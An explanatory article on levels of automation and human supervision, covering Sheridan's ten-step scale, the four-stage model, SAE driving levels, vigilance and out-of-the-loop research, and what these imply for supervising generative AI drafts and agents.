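# Levels of automation and human supervision of generative AI

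## What is a level of automation, and what does each level ask of people?

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how much of a task a machine does and what it leaves to a person. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s for machines that share work with a human operator. The best-known scale today is for cars and runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver. More recently, researchers and companies have drawn up similar scales for software that writes text or code, or acts on a user's behalf.

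A monthly sales report can be produced at four levels of automation. At the first, one person collects the figures, interprets them, drafts the text and sends it. At the second, a program corrects the spelling, proposes the next few words or lists possible headings, and the writer accepts or rejects each suggestion. At the third, the program drafts the whole report, and the writer has to read it closely enough to catch a wrong figure before it goes out. At the fourth, the program collects the figures on the first of the month, writes the report and sends it, and the person who used to write it may learn of a mistake only from a reader. At each level the person does less of the work, and their role changes from writing, to choosing among suggestions, to checking a draft, to being responsible for a report they never saw.

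Generative AI has made the last two arrangements possible for reports that follow no template. Generative AI models produce new text, images, code or other content from a prompt, the request a user types in. An agent is a generative model given tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, so that it can take actions over many steps. In their textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) use "agent" in an older, broader sense, for any technology that can do things on its own, including much simpler software. They define automation as a device or system that fully or partly performs a function that a person used to perform or conceivably could.

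### The ten-step scale

The ten-step scale comes from work on teleoperators, machines with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators search for, recover and handle objects under water at different degrees of automation. Divers were nearing their limits in depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot reliable enough to do one-of-a-kind jobs alone. The practical solution was to let a computer run by itself for short periods, with a person starting it, watching it and stepping in when necessary. One system of the time let an operator store a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. It repeated this until the nut came free, and then the computer returned control to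 the operator.

When work is divided like that, the scale specifies who does what in a single decision. Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce the wording most people see today, which dates from 2000. The table below breaks each step into its parts.

| Step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Everything, first-hand |
| 2 | Computer offers all the options | Person | Person | Everything, first-hand |
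| 3 | Computer offers a few options | Person | Person | Everything, first-hand |
| 4 | Computer suggests one option | Person | Person | Everything, first-hand |
| 5 | Computer | Person, by approving | Computer | The plan, before anything happens |
| 6 | Computer | Computer, unless the person vetoes within a set time | Computer | The plan, with time to stop it |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, always |
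| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the computer's own rules call for a report |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nothing; the computer acts without regard to the person |

Different parts of the scale measure different things. From step 2 to step 4 the computer narrows the choice, and the person still makes it. Steps 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. A program that drafts an email and waits for the user to press "send" works at step 5. If it sends the email after ten minutes unless the user stops it, it works at step 6, and a user who is away at lunch is treated as having consented. From step 7 upward the computer always decides and acts, and the steps differ only in how it reports to the person. At step 8 it reports only when asked, so people learn only about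 actions they have a reason to ask about.

Real systems do not always fit a single step. Hornbæk and colleagues assign step 4 to a cockpit system that recommends a way to avoid hitting the ground but lets the pilot ignore the recommendation. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from step 5 to step 8, depending on how long the pilot has to respond and what the system reports.

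Some researchers object to using a single scale. The ten-step scale puts automation and human control on the same axis, so more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) proposed separate axes for the two and urged designers to aim high on both. For example, a program could write an entire sales report by itself while linking every figure to its source and letting the user change or undo anything. The ten-step scale does not capture these forms of control.

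### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten steps describe the choice of an action, but most tasks also involve much work before and after that choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The stages follow a simple model of how a human operator works, in which the operator senses, perceives, decides and responds. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

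In a hospital, software can gather information by flagging abnormal readings in a patient's data, analyse it by combining the symptoms into a likely diagnosis, and choose an action by recommending a treatment. A programmed infusion pump can then carry the treatment out. The hospital can set the level of automation for each stage almost independently, so two wards can both be "partly automated" while their doctors do quite different work. In a ward where the software makes the diagnosis and the doctor chooses the treatment, the doctor has to decide how far to trust a diagnosis they didn't make. In a ward where the doctor makes the diagnosis and the software picks the drug, the doctor has to check a prescription against a diagnosis they know well.

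Hornbæk and colleagues draw the line between analysing and choosing where a system begins to rely on assumptions about costs and values. Every decision contains such assumptions, whether or not anyone has written them down. They list medical diagnosis support under choosing, although the diagnosis in the hospital example belongs to analysis. Both classifications can be right, depending on the system's output. A program that reports a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia has analysed the symptoms, while one that marks the same patient for antibiotics also assumes, on somebody's behalf, that missing an infection is worse than giving an unneeded drug.

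When automation is rated separately at each of four stages, it isn't always clear which of two systems is more automated. A system that runs every stage at a higher level than another is more automated. But one system might analyse everything and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, while another analyses only a little and also proposes a treatment. Neither is clearly more automated, because there is no common unit for comparing levels across stages.

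Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation takes over human work and also changes the work that remains. Designers who follow the model first consider the effect on people's performance, then how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### The six levels of driving automation

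SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, took a different approach for cars in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard first appeared in January 2014 and reached its present form in April 2021. ISO, the international standards body, issued a technically equivalent text the same year. According to DIN, the German standards body, a joint project to replace the 2021 text began in August 2023. In September 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current and under review, so the levels below remain in force.

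J3016 divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to whatever appears on the road. These make up most of what SAE calls the dynamic driving task. The levels also depend on the operating domain (SAE's "operational design domain"), which is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight. They depend too on the fallback, the person or system that must handle the driving when the automation cannot continue. *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains the six levels in these terms.

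| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request | Limited |
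| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 0 includes cars with quite advanced safety equipment. SAE does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment in a dangerous situation and doesn't change the driver's role. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, does count because it works continuously, and on its own it is a Level 1 feature. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were well-known Level 2 systems when SAE published the current edition. For Level 3, ISO and SAE International (2021) give the example of a feature that drives in heavy traffic on controlled-access motorways. Their Level 4 example drives by itself within a mapped city centre. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive itself,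 though *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the standard and its critics, points out that even SAE's "unconditional" does not mean anywhere on earth.

The boundaries on either side of Level 3 matter most to the person in the driver's seat. The duty to watch the road ends at Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee in charge of J3016, explained in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that a Level 2 driver has to be ready to take over "with or without notice", for example when another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead. The system steers and keeps its speed, but it cannot detect and respond to everything, and it may fail without warning. For that reason, Super Cruise uses a camera to track the driver's face and switches off if the driver stops paying attention.

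At Level 3 the system monitors the driving. Wendling wrote that it must handle every urgent or dangerous situation itself before it may hand the driving over to the person, which German law already required. The person may do something else in the meantime but must remain able to drive, because a takeover request, the signal that a person must now step in, can come at any time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide for the public, draws the boundary by whether people have to pay attention. If they do, they are still driving, even while the car steers, brakes and accelerates.

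People have to be the fallback at Level 3 but not at Level 4. Wendling's example for SAE International was a car that detects a fault in its own system. A Level 3 car will often be able to pull over to the shoulder, but on a bridge without one it may have nowhere to stop safely. Because it cannot guarantee a safe stop every time, it stays at Level 3. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state on its own, whatever the people inside are doing. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person may have to drive at Level 3 to stay safe, but at Level 4 only to reach the destination.

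The same boundary applies to cars with nobody on board. Suppose a driverless taxi can pass a double-parked van only by crossing into the oncoming lane, so it calls an operations centre. Wendling classed the taxi as Level 3 if a staff member there steers it past the van with a joystick, because a person is doing the driving, and as Level 4 if the staff member sends an instruction and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

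### What a level describes, and what it does not

Carmakers and journalists often speak of "a Level 2 car". Strictly, there is no such thing. A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, and one car may have several features at different levels. Wendling described a car with a Level 3 motorway feature: the driver drives to the motorway, lets the system take over there, and drives again from the exit. The level can also change at the press of a button. Kim and colleagues note that a driver who has adaptive cruise control on, at Level 1, and then switches on automated steering moves to Level 2, where the driver no longer controls either steering or speed and still has to watch everything. (They use lane keeping assistance as their example. SAE counts such a feature only if it steers continuously, and leaves out the kind that nudges the car back into its lane.)

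A level also describes the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. In October 2025, a Changan car in driver-assistance mode hit a stalled semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. The system had not detected the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. Under J3016, the driver had been driving throughout. A level therefore describes how much attention a task requires of people, not how much they give it.

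SAE attaches other warnings to its levels, and people routinely ignore them. J3016 is a set of definitions and, as ANSI notes, sets no requirements for cars. In it, SAE advises against the terms "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless" because people use them inconsistently. SAE also describes the levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and a higher number does not indicate a better system. Liza Dixon, a researcher in human–machine interaction, drew attention to that passage in March 2021, when Honda had just announced the first certified Level 3 car. The Next Web (2021) took up her point and concluded that "levels" had always been a bad word because it suggests a video game in which the player advances to the final stage.

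There are no half-levels either, though suppliers sell "Level 2+" systems and Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.9". Wendling objected that a person either must pay attention or need not. A system that does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" leaves its user with the full duty of a Level 2 driver, although the plus sign changes what the buyer expects.

### The driver's point of view

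People misread the SAE levels so often that some researchers blame the levels themselves. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) that the levels take an engineer's view, when the public needs to know what the person in the car has to do. He adds that they leave out everything a driver does besides driving, such as making sure the children have their seat belts on or helping after a crash. He proposes replacing the numbers with five modes.

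| Mode | Who drives | What the person has to do | Who answers for driving errors | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help | Drive | Person | 1 and part of 2 |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Keep eyes on the road and take over at once if something goes wrong | Person, unless no reasonable driver could have stepped in | 2 and 3 |
| Automated | Vehicle | Look after passengers, cargo and the aftermath of a crash | Not the person | 4 and 5 |
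| Autonomous | Vehicle | Nothing | There is no driver to blame | 4 and 5, with the other safety duties added |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Monitor as a trained safety driver | The testing organisation | None |

The modes improve on the levels in at least one respect, because each comes with a statement of who is to blame. They also limit what a carmaker may fairly ask of drivers. Koopman holds that an ordinary driver without special training can supervise a car that keeps its lane and its distance on a highway. Once the car makes turns at intersections, he thinks ordinary drivers can't supervise it with reasonable safety, and the car belongs under road testing. J3016 sets no such limit, because SAE assigns people a role without asking whether they can fill it.

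Koopman's placement of Level 3 is harder to accept. He puts it in the supervised mode, beside Level 2, because he reads J3016 as making the Level 3 driver responsible for monitoring the vehicle and jumping in even without notice. Wendling's account to SAE International is nearly the reverse, with the system handling all urgent situations before it asks anyone to drive. The two accounts differ over failures that the system does not detect. If the car misses a problem and so gives no takeover request, someone still has to notice, and Koopman worries that it will be the person who has just been told to relax. He reports that companies use "Level 3" in both senses, some expecting the driver to notice trouble and others expecting the car to stop safely by itself.

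Koopman offers his modes for public discussion, as a complement to the SAE levels, which he leaves to engineers. Wendling's defence of the levels is compatible with this. She called J3016 a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and she observed that its critics need its vocabulary to make their argument. The levels also provide the fixed terms that rules and contracts need. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, add that the standard is useful as a record of what the field was learning as its definitions changed.

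The boundaries between levels have also begun to affect legal liability. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published mandatory standards for Level 2 systems, which take effect in January 2027, and for Levels 3 and 4, which take effect that July. Carmakers had often escaped blame at Level 2 by arguing that the feature was only an assistant and the driver should have paid attention. At Levels 3 and 4, City News Service reports, they will bear some of the legal responsibility. SAE's refusal to allow in-between levels is useful here, because a regulator needs a clear boundary at which to shift liability.

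Kim and colleagues cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. They also found that the owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, BMW and other makers use each firm's own product names and omit the levels. A buyer may therefore hear "Level 2" from the salesman but not find it in the manual that sets out the driver's duties. The paper's main proposal is to rate what a system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do, instead of combining them in one number. The proposal rests on a workshop with seven European experts and a selective reading of documents, which is thin support for a redesign, though Shneiderman had made a similar case for two separate axes on quite different grounds.

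Kim and colleagues concede that a better scheme is hard to produce. The alternatives written from the driver's side disagree about how to classify Level 3. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute sorts driving into assisted, automated and autonomous modes, and its "automated" mode is Level 3, in which drivers must resume driving when the system prompts them to. Koopman's "automated" mode excludes Level 3. MEDIATOR, a European research project, grouped Levels 3 and 4 together as "demonstration driving". Another group of researchers tested new names for the six levels and found ones that people understood for Levels 0, 1 and 5, but no satisfactory names for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

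## Why can partial automation need more constant attention than full automation or none?

Partial automation takes over the activity that used to hold the driver's attention, but the driver still has to pay attention. PAVE (2026), a group that explains automated vehicles to the public, tells Level 2 drivers in a handout on the SAE levels that they "must constantly supervise" the car. Level 4 passengers get no such instruction, and Level 0 drivers hardly need one, because nobody can steer for long without looking at the road.

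### Watching without acting

People who drive by hand watch the road because they steer by what they see. If they look away for too long, the car drifts, and the drift brings their eyes back. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same link in control rooms. Operators who run a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control it, but they may miss changes in the others.

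A fully automated car can still fail. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, a later review of the problems Bainbridge raised, Strauch argues that no system can be free of possible failure, because removing the operators does not remove human error. But a fully automated car isn't designed to rely on a passenger to catch failures, so the passenger can sleep.

A driver using Level 2 automation has to see everything a manual driver sees and also judge whether the car is responding to it. The driver doesn't act on that judgement until something goes wrong, so a driver who stops checking gets no corrective feedback before then.

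Whether supervising partial automation takes more constant attention than doing the whole job by hand depends on the job. *Minimum Required Attention*, by Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, describes driving as partly self-paced. A manual driver can slow down, leave a longer gap and choose a quiet moment to glance at the map. A Level 2 driver has some of the same freedom but cannot choose when the system will make a mistake, so looking away on a quiet stretch of road is less safe than it is for a manual driver. The difference is modest for driving, since manual driving already needs attention most of the time. It is much larger for work that used to stop whenever the worker did. Someone deleting old files by hand can go to lunch halfway through and no more files will be deleted until they return, but an agent doing the same job may keep deleting files while they are away.

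### Required attention, attention given and effort felt

"Attention" can mean what a task requires, what a person gives it, or how hard the person feels they are working. The claim that partial automation needs more constant attention is about the first of these, the attention someone would have to give to catch errors in time. That requirement depends on the machine, the task and the surroundings, so it doesn't fall when, for example, a driver dozes off.

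Kircher and Ahlström wanted a standard of this kind because older definitions of inattention were either too strict or relied on hindsight. Treating every glance off the road as inattention faults safe drivers, while waiting for a crash misses inattentive drivers who happen to avoid one. A workable definition might make it possible to detect inattention before anything bad happens, according to Medical Xpress' *How much attention do drivers need to pay?* (2016).

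A driver's attention is hard to measure. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international approval rules for Level 2 cars, requires carmakers to monitor whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both. UNECE, the United Nations body that issues the rules, acknowledges there that this monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered.

The effort people feel can change independently of both. In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019), 16 people drove a Tesla on Dutch motorways with and without its automation. Drivers who owned a Tesla felt that the automation lightened the work, but a test of drivers' response times to sounds indicated a higher mental load. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, a study of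 eight drivers, partial automation felt more demanding than driving by hand. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies and found no significant difference in workload, although drivers looked away from the road more often when the system was on.

People are also poor judges of how much they have noticed. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites her own analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their awareness had very little relation to objective measures of it. A driver whose attention lapsed may sincerely report having paid attention the whole time.

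### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with whatever they could not automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Level 2 cars show the same pattern. UNECE acknowledges that a system may fail to follow every country's traffic rules when it changes lanes or makes other manoeuvres, and its remedy is to keep the driver involved.

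In an automated plant, operators mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge showed that watching undermines their ability to take over. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when the machine fails. Conditions are also likely to be abnormal then, which calls for more skill than usual.

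Knowledge fades in the same way, and some of it never forms, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the result. A person who only watches has little chance to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

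Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's wartime and post-war vigilance research, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. (Psychologists call the decline in detection over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement.) She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so automatic alarms have to do it. But then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

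Bainbridge's most serious objection would apply even to a supervisor who never tired. The plant's owners installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, and they then ask the operator to check that it is doing so correctly. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this an impossible task, since if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see what the operator would base that judgement on.

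She suggested keeping the automation but letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators if that was impractical. Operators seem to have felt the need for time in manual control themselves. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the staff would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

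Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied it since the 1990s, divides awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) measured all three by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the operators about it.

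Suppose a broken-down trailer is in the lane ahead of a Level 2 car. A driver who is reading a message doesn't see it. Another driver sees the trailer but assumes the car has detected it too, which is a failure of understanding. A third realises that the car is not slowing down but expects it to brake at the last moment, because it always has before. Similar errors occur outside driving. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* gives Endsley's list of them, including failing to monitor data, using the wrong mental model and assuming that current trends will continue.

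Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, attributes the loss of awareness partly to vigilance and misplaced trust. Changes in feedback also contribute, because automation can remove or hide cues that operators used to get. Bainbridge had warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 kept compensating during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, use the case to warn designers of AI assistants about sudden handovers.

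Endsley also points to passive processing, in which people take in less from watching a decision than from making one, even if they look at the same information. This would happen even if the supervisor never got bored and the displays were perfect. It also happens when people read a letter that somebody else wrote.

### When watching must be constant

A person has to watch a task constantly only if errors can occur, no warning signals them, and someone has to catch them within seconds. If any of these conditions is missing, the person can safely look away for a while.

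The longest a person can safely look away from an automated system is *h* − *r*, where *h* is the time between the first visible sign of an error and the harm, and *r* is the time the person needs to understand what is happening and respond. This limit allows for the worst case, in which the sign appears just after the person looks away. If a crash takes six seconds to develop and the driver needs two seconds to react, the driver can look away for at most four seconds, during which a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 120 metres. If *r* is longer than *h*, even constant watching is not enough. Bainbridge concluded that plants that can fail within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

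| Case | Can errors occur? | Do they come unannounced? | Must someone catch them within seconds? | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Watch constantly |
| Level 3 car | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Respond to a takeover request |
| Draft letter awaiting review | Yes | Yes | No | Check it thoroughly before sending |
| Agent deleting files with no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes, or even faster | Watch constantly, perhaps in vain |

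A Level 2 car meets every condition because it cannot handle everything on the road and may fail without warning. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, estimates that an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash within "a handful or two" of seconds, while a driver who has mentally tuned out may need tens of seconds to regain awareness. Inattention lengthens both the time between looks at the road and the time the driver needs to respond. If the car swerves or accelerates too suddenly for an ordinary driver to correct, Koopman considers that a design defect and objects to blaming the driver.

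**The Level 3 car** also makes errors, but its makers must deal with the other two conditions, because the system has to handle urgent situations itself and request a takeover before it hands over the driving. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads, the car's built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the system issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the system minimises the risk, for example by stopping the car.

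*Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, mentions rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, in which the driver must take over although the system may not issue a request. In those cases, the Level 3 driver is briefly in the same position as a Level 2 driver, but has been allowed to look elsewhere.

Checking a letter drafted by a language model is less urgent than supervising a partly automated car, because an error in the letter does no harm until someone sends it. The model can put a wrong date or an invented reference into a fluent paragraph, and nothing on the page marks it as wrong. But the reader can stop halfway, come back later, look up the date or pass the letter to a colleague. Mackworth's finding that vigilance declines within half an hour matters much less to someone who can take a break at any time.

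People checking generated text don't have to watch it constantly, but they still have to read it closely, and being able to do so at leisure doesn't make a false date easier to spot. They also lack the understanding that comes from having written the text. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift from producing work to evaluating it, and cites programmers who could not guess where a bug might be in code that a model had written. Checking can even take more work than the automation saves. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

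Sellen and Horvitz apply Bainbridge's concerns about vigilance, takeover, lost skills and misplaced trust to AI assistants in general. When a drafted letter waits for a person to review it, the concerns about lost skills and misplaced trust apply well. Those about vigilance and sudden takeover apply only weakly, unless the reviewer faces a long queue of drafts or the program sends each letter after ten minutes if nobody objects.

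**The agent that deletes files** is closer to the car, but worse in that a user watching it may see a deletion only after it has happened, while a driver can often see the trailer before the car reaches it. The agent may delete a folder that its user still needs and then accurately report that it has completed the task. If there is no backup, the harm is immediate.

Changing the setup often works better than watching the agent more closely. If the agent must first show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action, the deletion waits for review as the letter does. The user still needs to check the list of files carefully, but doesn't have to watch the agent work. If deleted files go to a folder from which they can be restored for 30 days, the user has 30 days to catch a mistake instead of an instant. So an agent can need constant watching during one action and only an occasional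 check during the next, even though the user has not changed any setting that looks like a level of automation.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

The arithmetic above does not depend on how often the machine makes errors. A Level 2 car that fails once a year gives its driver no more time to react than one that fails every day. As long as drivers have to catch every dangerous error, they need to be just as attentive when errors are rare, but they tend to become less so.

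Koopman describes a car that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every sign or will switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, he doubts that anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Endsley calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. The more reliable and robust the automation is, and the more it does, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. UNECE gives the same warning about drivers and adds that some may mistake a good Level 2 system for full automation.

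Drivers learn what to expect of a car more from driving it than from the manual, and they learn this separately for each ability. Someone whose car struggles where the motorway divides will watch closely there and relax at traffic lights. Koopman therefore suggests that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they must handle every light themselves. Reliable automation also gives people less practice at taking over. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

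Unreliable machines are not easy to supervise. Their frequent errors keep people alert but also give them more to catch. Simkute and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers could not effectively monitor unreliable automation, and detected conflicts between aircraft better without it.

Total harm arguably matters more than the supervisor's difficulties. If a system makes far fewer errors, people may be safer even though they catch a smaller share of them. In an invented example, one system makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres and its drivers miss 5 per cent of them, so five go uncaught. A better system makes ten errors over the same distance and its less attentive drivers miss 30 per cent, so three go uncaught. The second system would do worse than the first only if its drivers missed more than half of its errors. A system that made fewer than five errors over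 that distance would do better than the first even with nobody watching.

The reply is sound but incomplete. Kaber and Endsley's experiment gives it some support, since their 30 students missed the most targets when they had no help from the computer. But counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Three errors that catch drivers completely unprepared could do more damage than five that they partly expected. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who helped devise the four-stage model of automation, argued in a presentation at NASA that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, which, according to Endsley, he calls the lumberjack effect.

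The figures also assume that drivers keep the skill to intervene, and Bainbridge gives good reason to doubt that they would over a period of years. The reply also does not justify leaving the drivers as they are. If the better system's drivers missed 10 per cent of its errors instead of 30, one error would get through instead of three. Koopman wants carmakers to pursue that gain by making the car manage the driver's attention, slow down when it lapses, and stop safely if the driver does not respond.

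## How well do people supervise partly automated machines?

People who supervise partly automated machines tend to do well while the machine works and worse when it fails. The evidence comes from studies of radar monitoring, simulated control rooms, flight simulators and ordinary cars. Researchers still disagree about how far it applies to trained professionals.

### Missing rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before missing too much. Norman Mackworth, the psychologist whose findings Bainbridge relied on, isolated the most monotonous part of the job in his clock test. An observer sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step each second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about 24 times an hour. Observers missed about 15 per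 cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

This vigilance decrement is steeper in some jobs than in others. Some critics pointed out that close simulations of radar and sonar search showed no sharp early drop, and at most a slow decline over two hours. In a 1970s study, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, and they too took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

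Unlike Mackworth's observers, most supervisors have several jobs at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

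After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. The effect seems to depend on predictability as much as on quality, since one of the constant groups had consistently poor automation. Participants detected the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but missed them when they had other work to do. The researchers called this complacency, but a person with two other jobs has a sensible reason to look less often at the one a machine is handling.

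### Staying involved in the decision

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when a person has to take over an automated task. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches recommendations from stored knowledge, and varied how much control the operators kept. Then the expert system failed. Operators with low awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Operators who had kept some control lost less awareness than those under full automation. They thought passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

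*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from a later experiment on aiming weapons. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Both forms of automation reduced tracking errors compared with manual control.

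These results are compatible with the claim that partial automation can need more constant attention than full automation, because "full automation" in both experiments means that the machine makes the decisions while a person remains responsible for coping when it fails. The driving equivalent would be a car that does everything but relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over when it fails. Intermediate automation can therefore keep that person more alert than this kind of full automation would, while still demanding far more attention than a car that needs no human fallback.

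Intermediate levels of automation don't always work best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, compared several ways of dividing a dynamic control task between person and computer. People's situation awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation, and so did the workload they reported.

### Eighteen experiments combined

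Individual experiments in this field are often small, and their results conflict. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage of the task or also took on a later stage, such as recommending an action as well as making a diagnosis.

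Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and from worst to best on each outcome, treating conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings and averaged it across experiments. A correlation of +1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

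| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

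The first two rows show the trade-off behind Wickens's lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall farther. Situation awareness fell as automation increased. Workload fell too, but the decrease narrowly missed statistical significance, and the direction of the effect varied between experiments.

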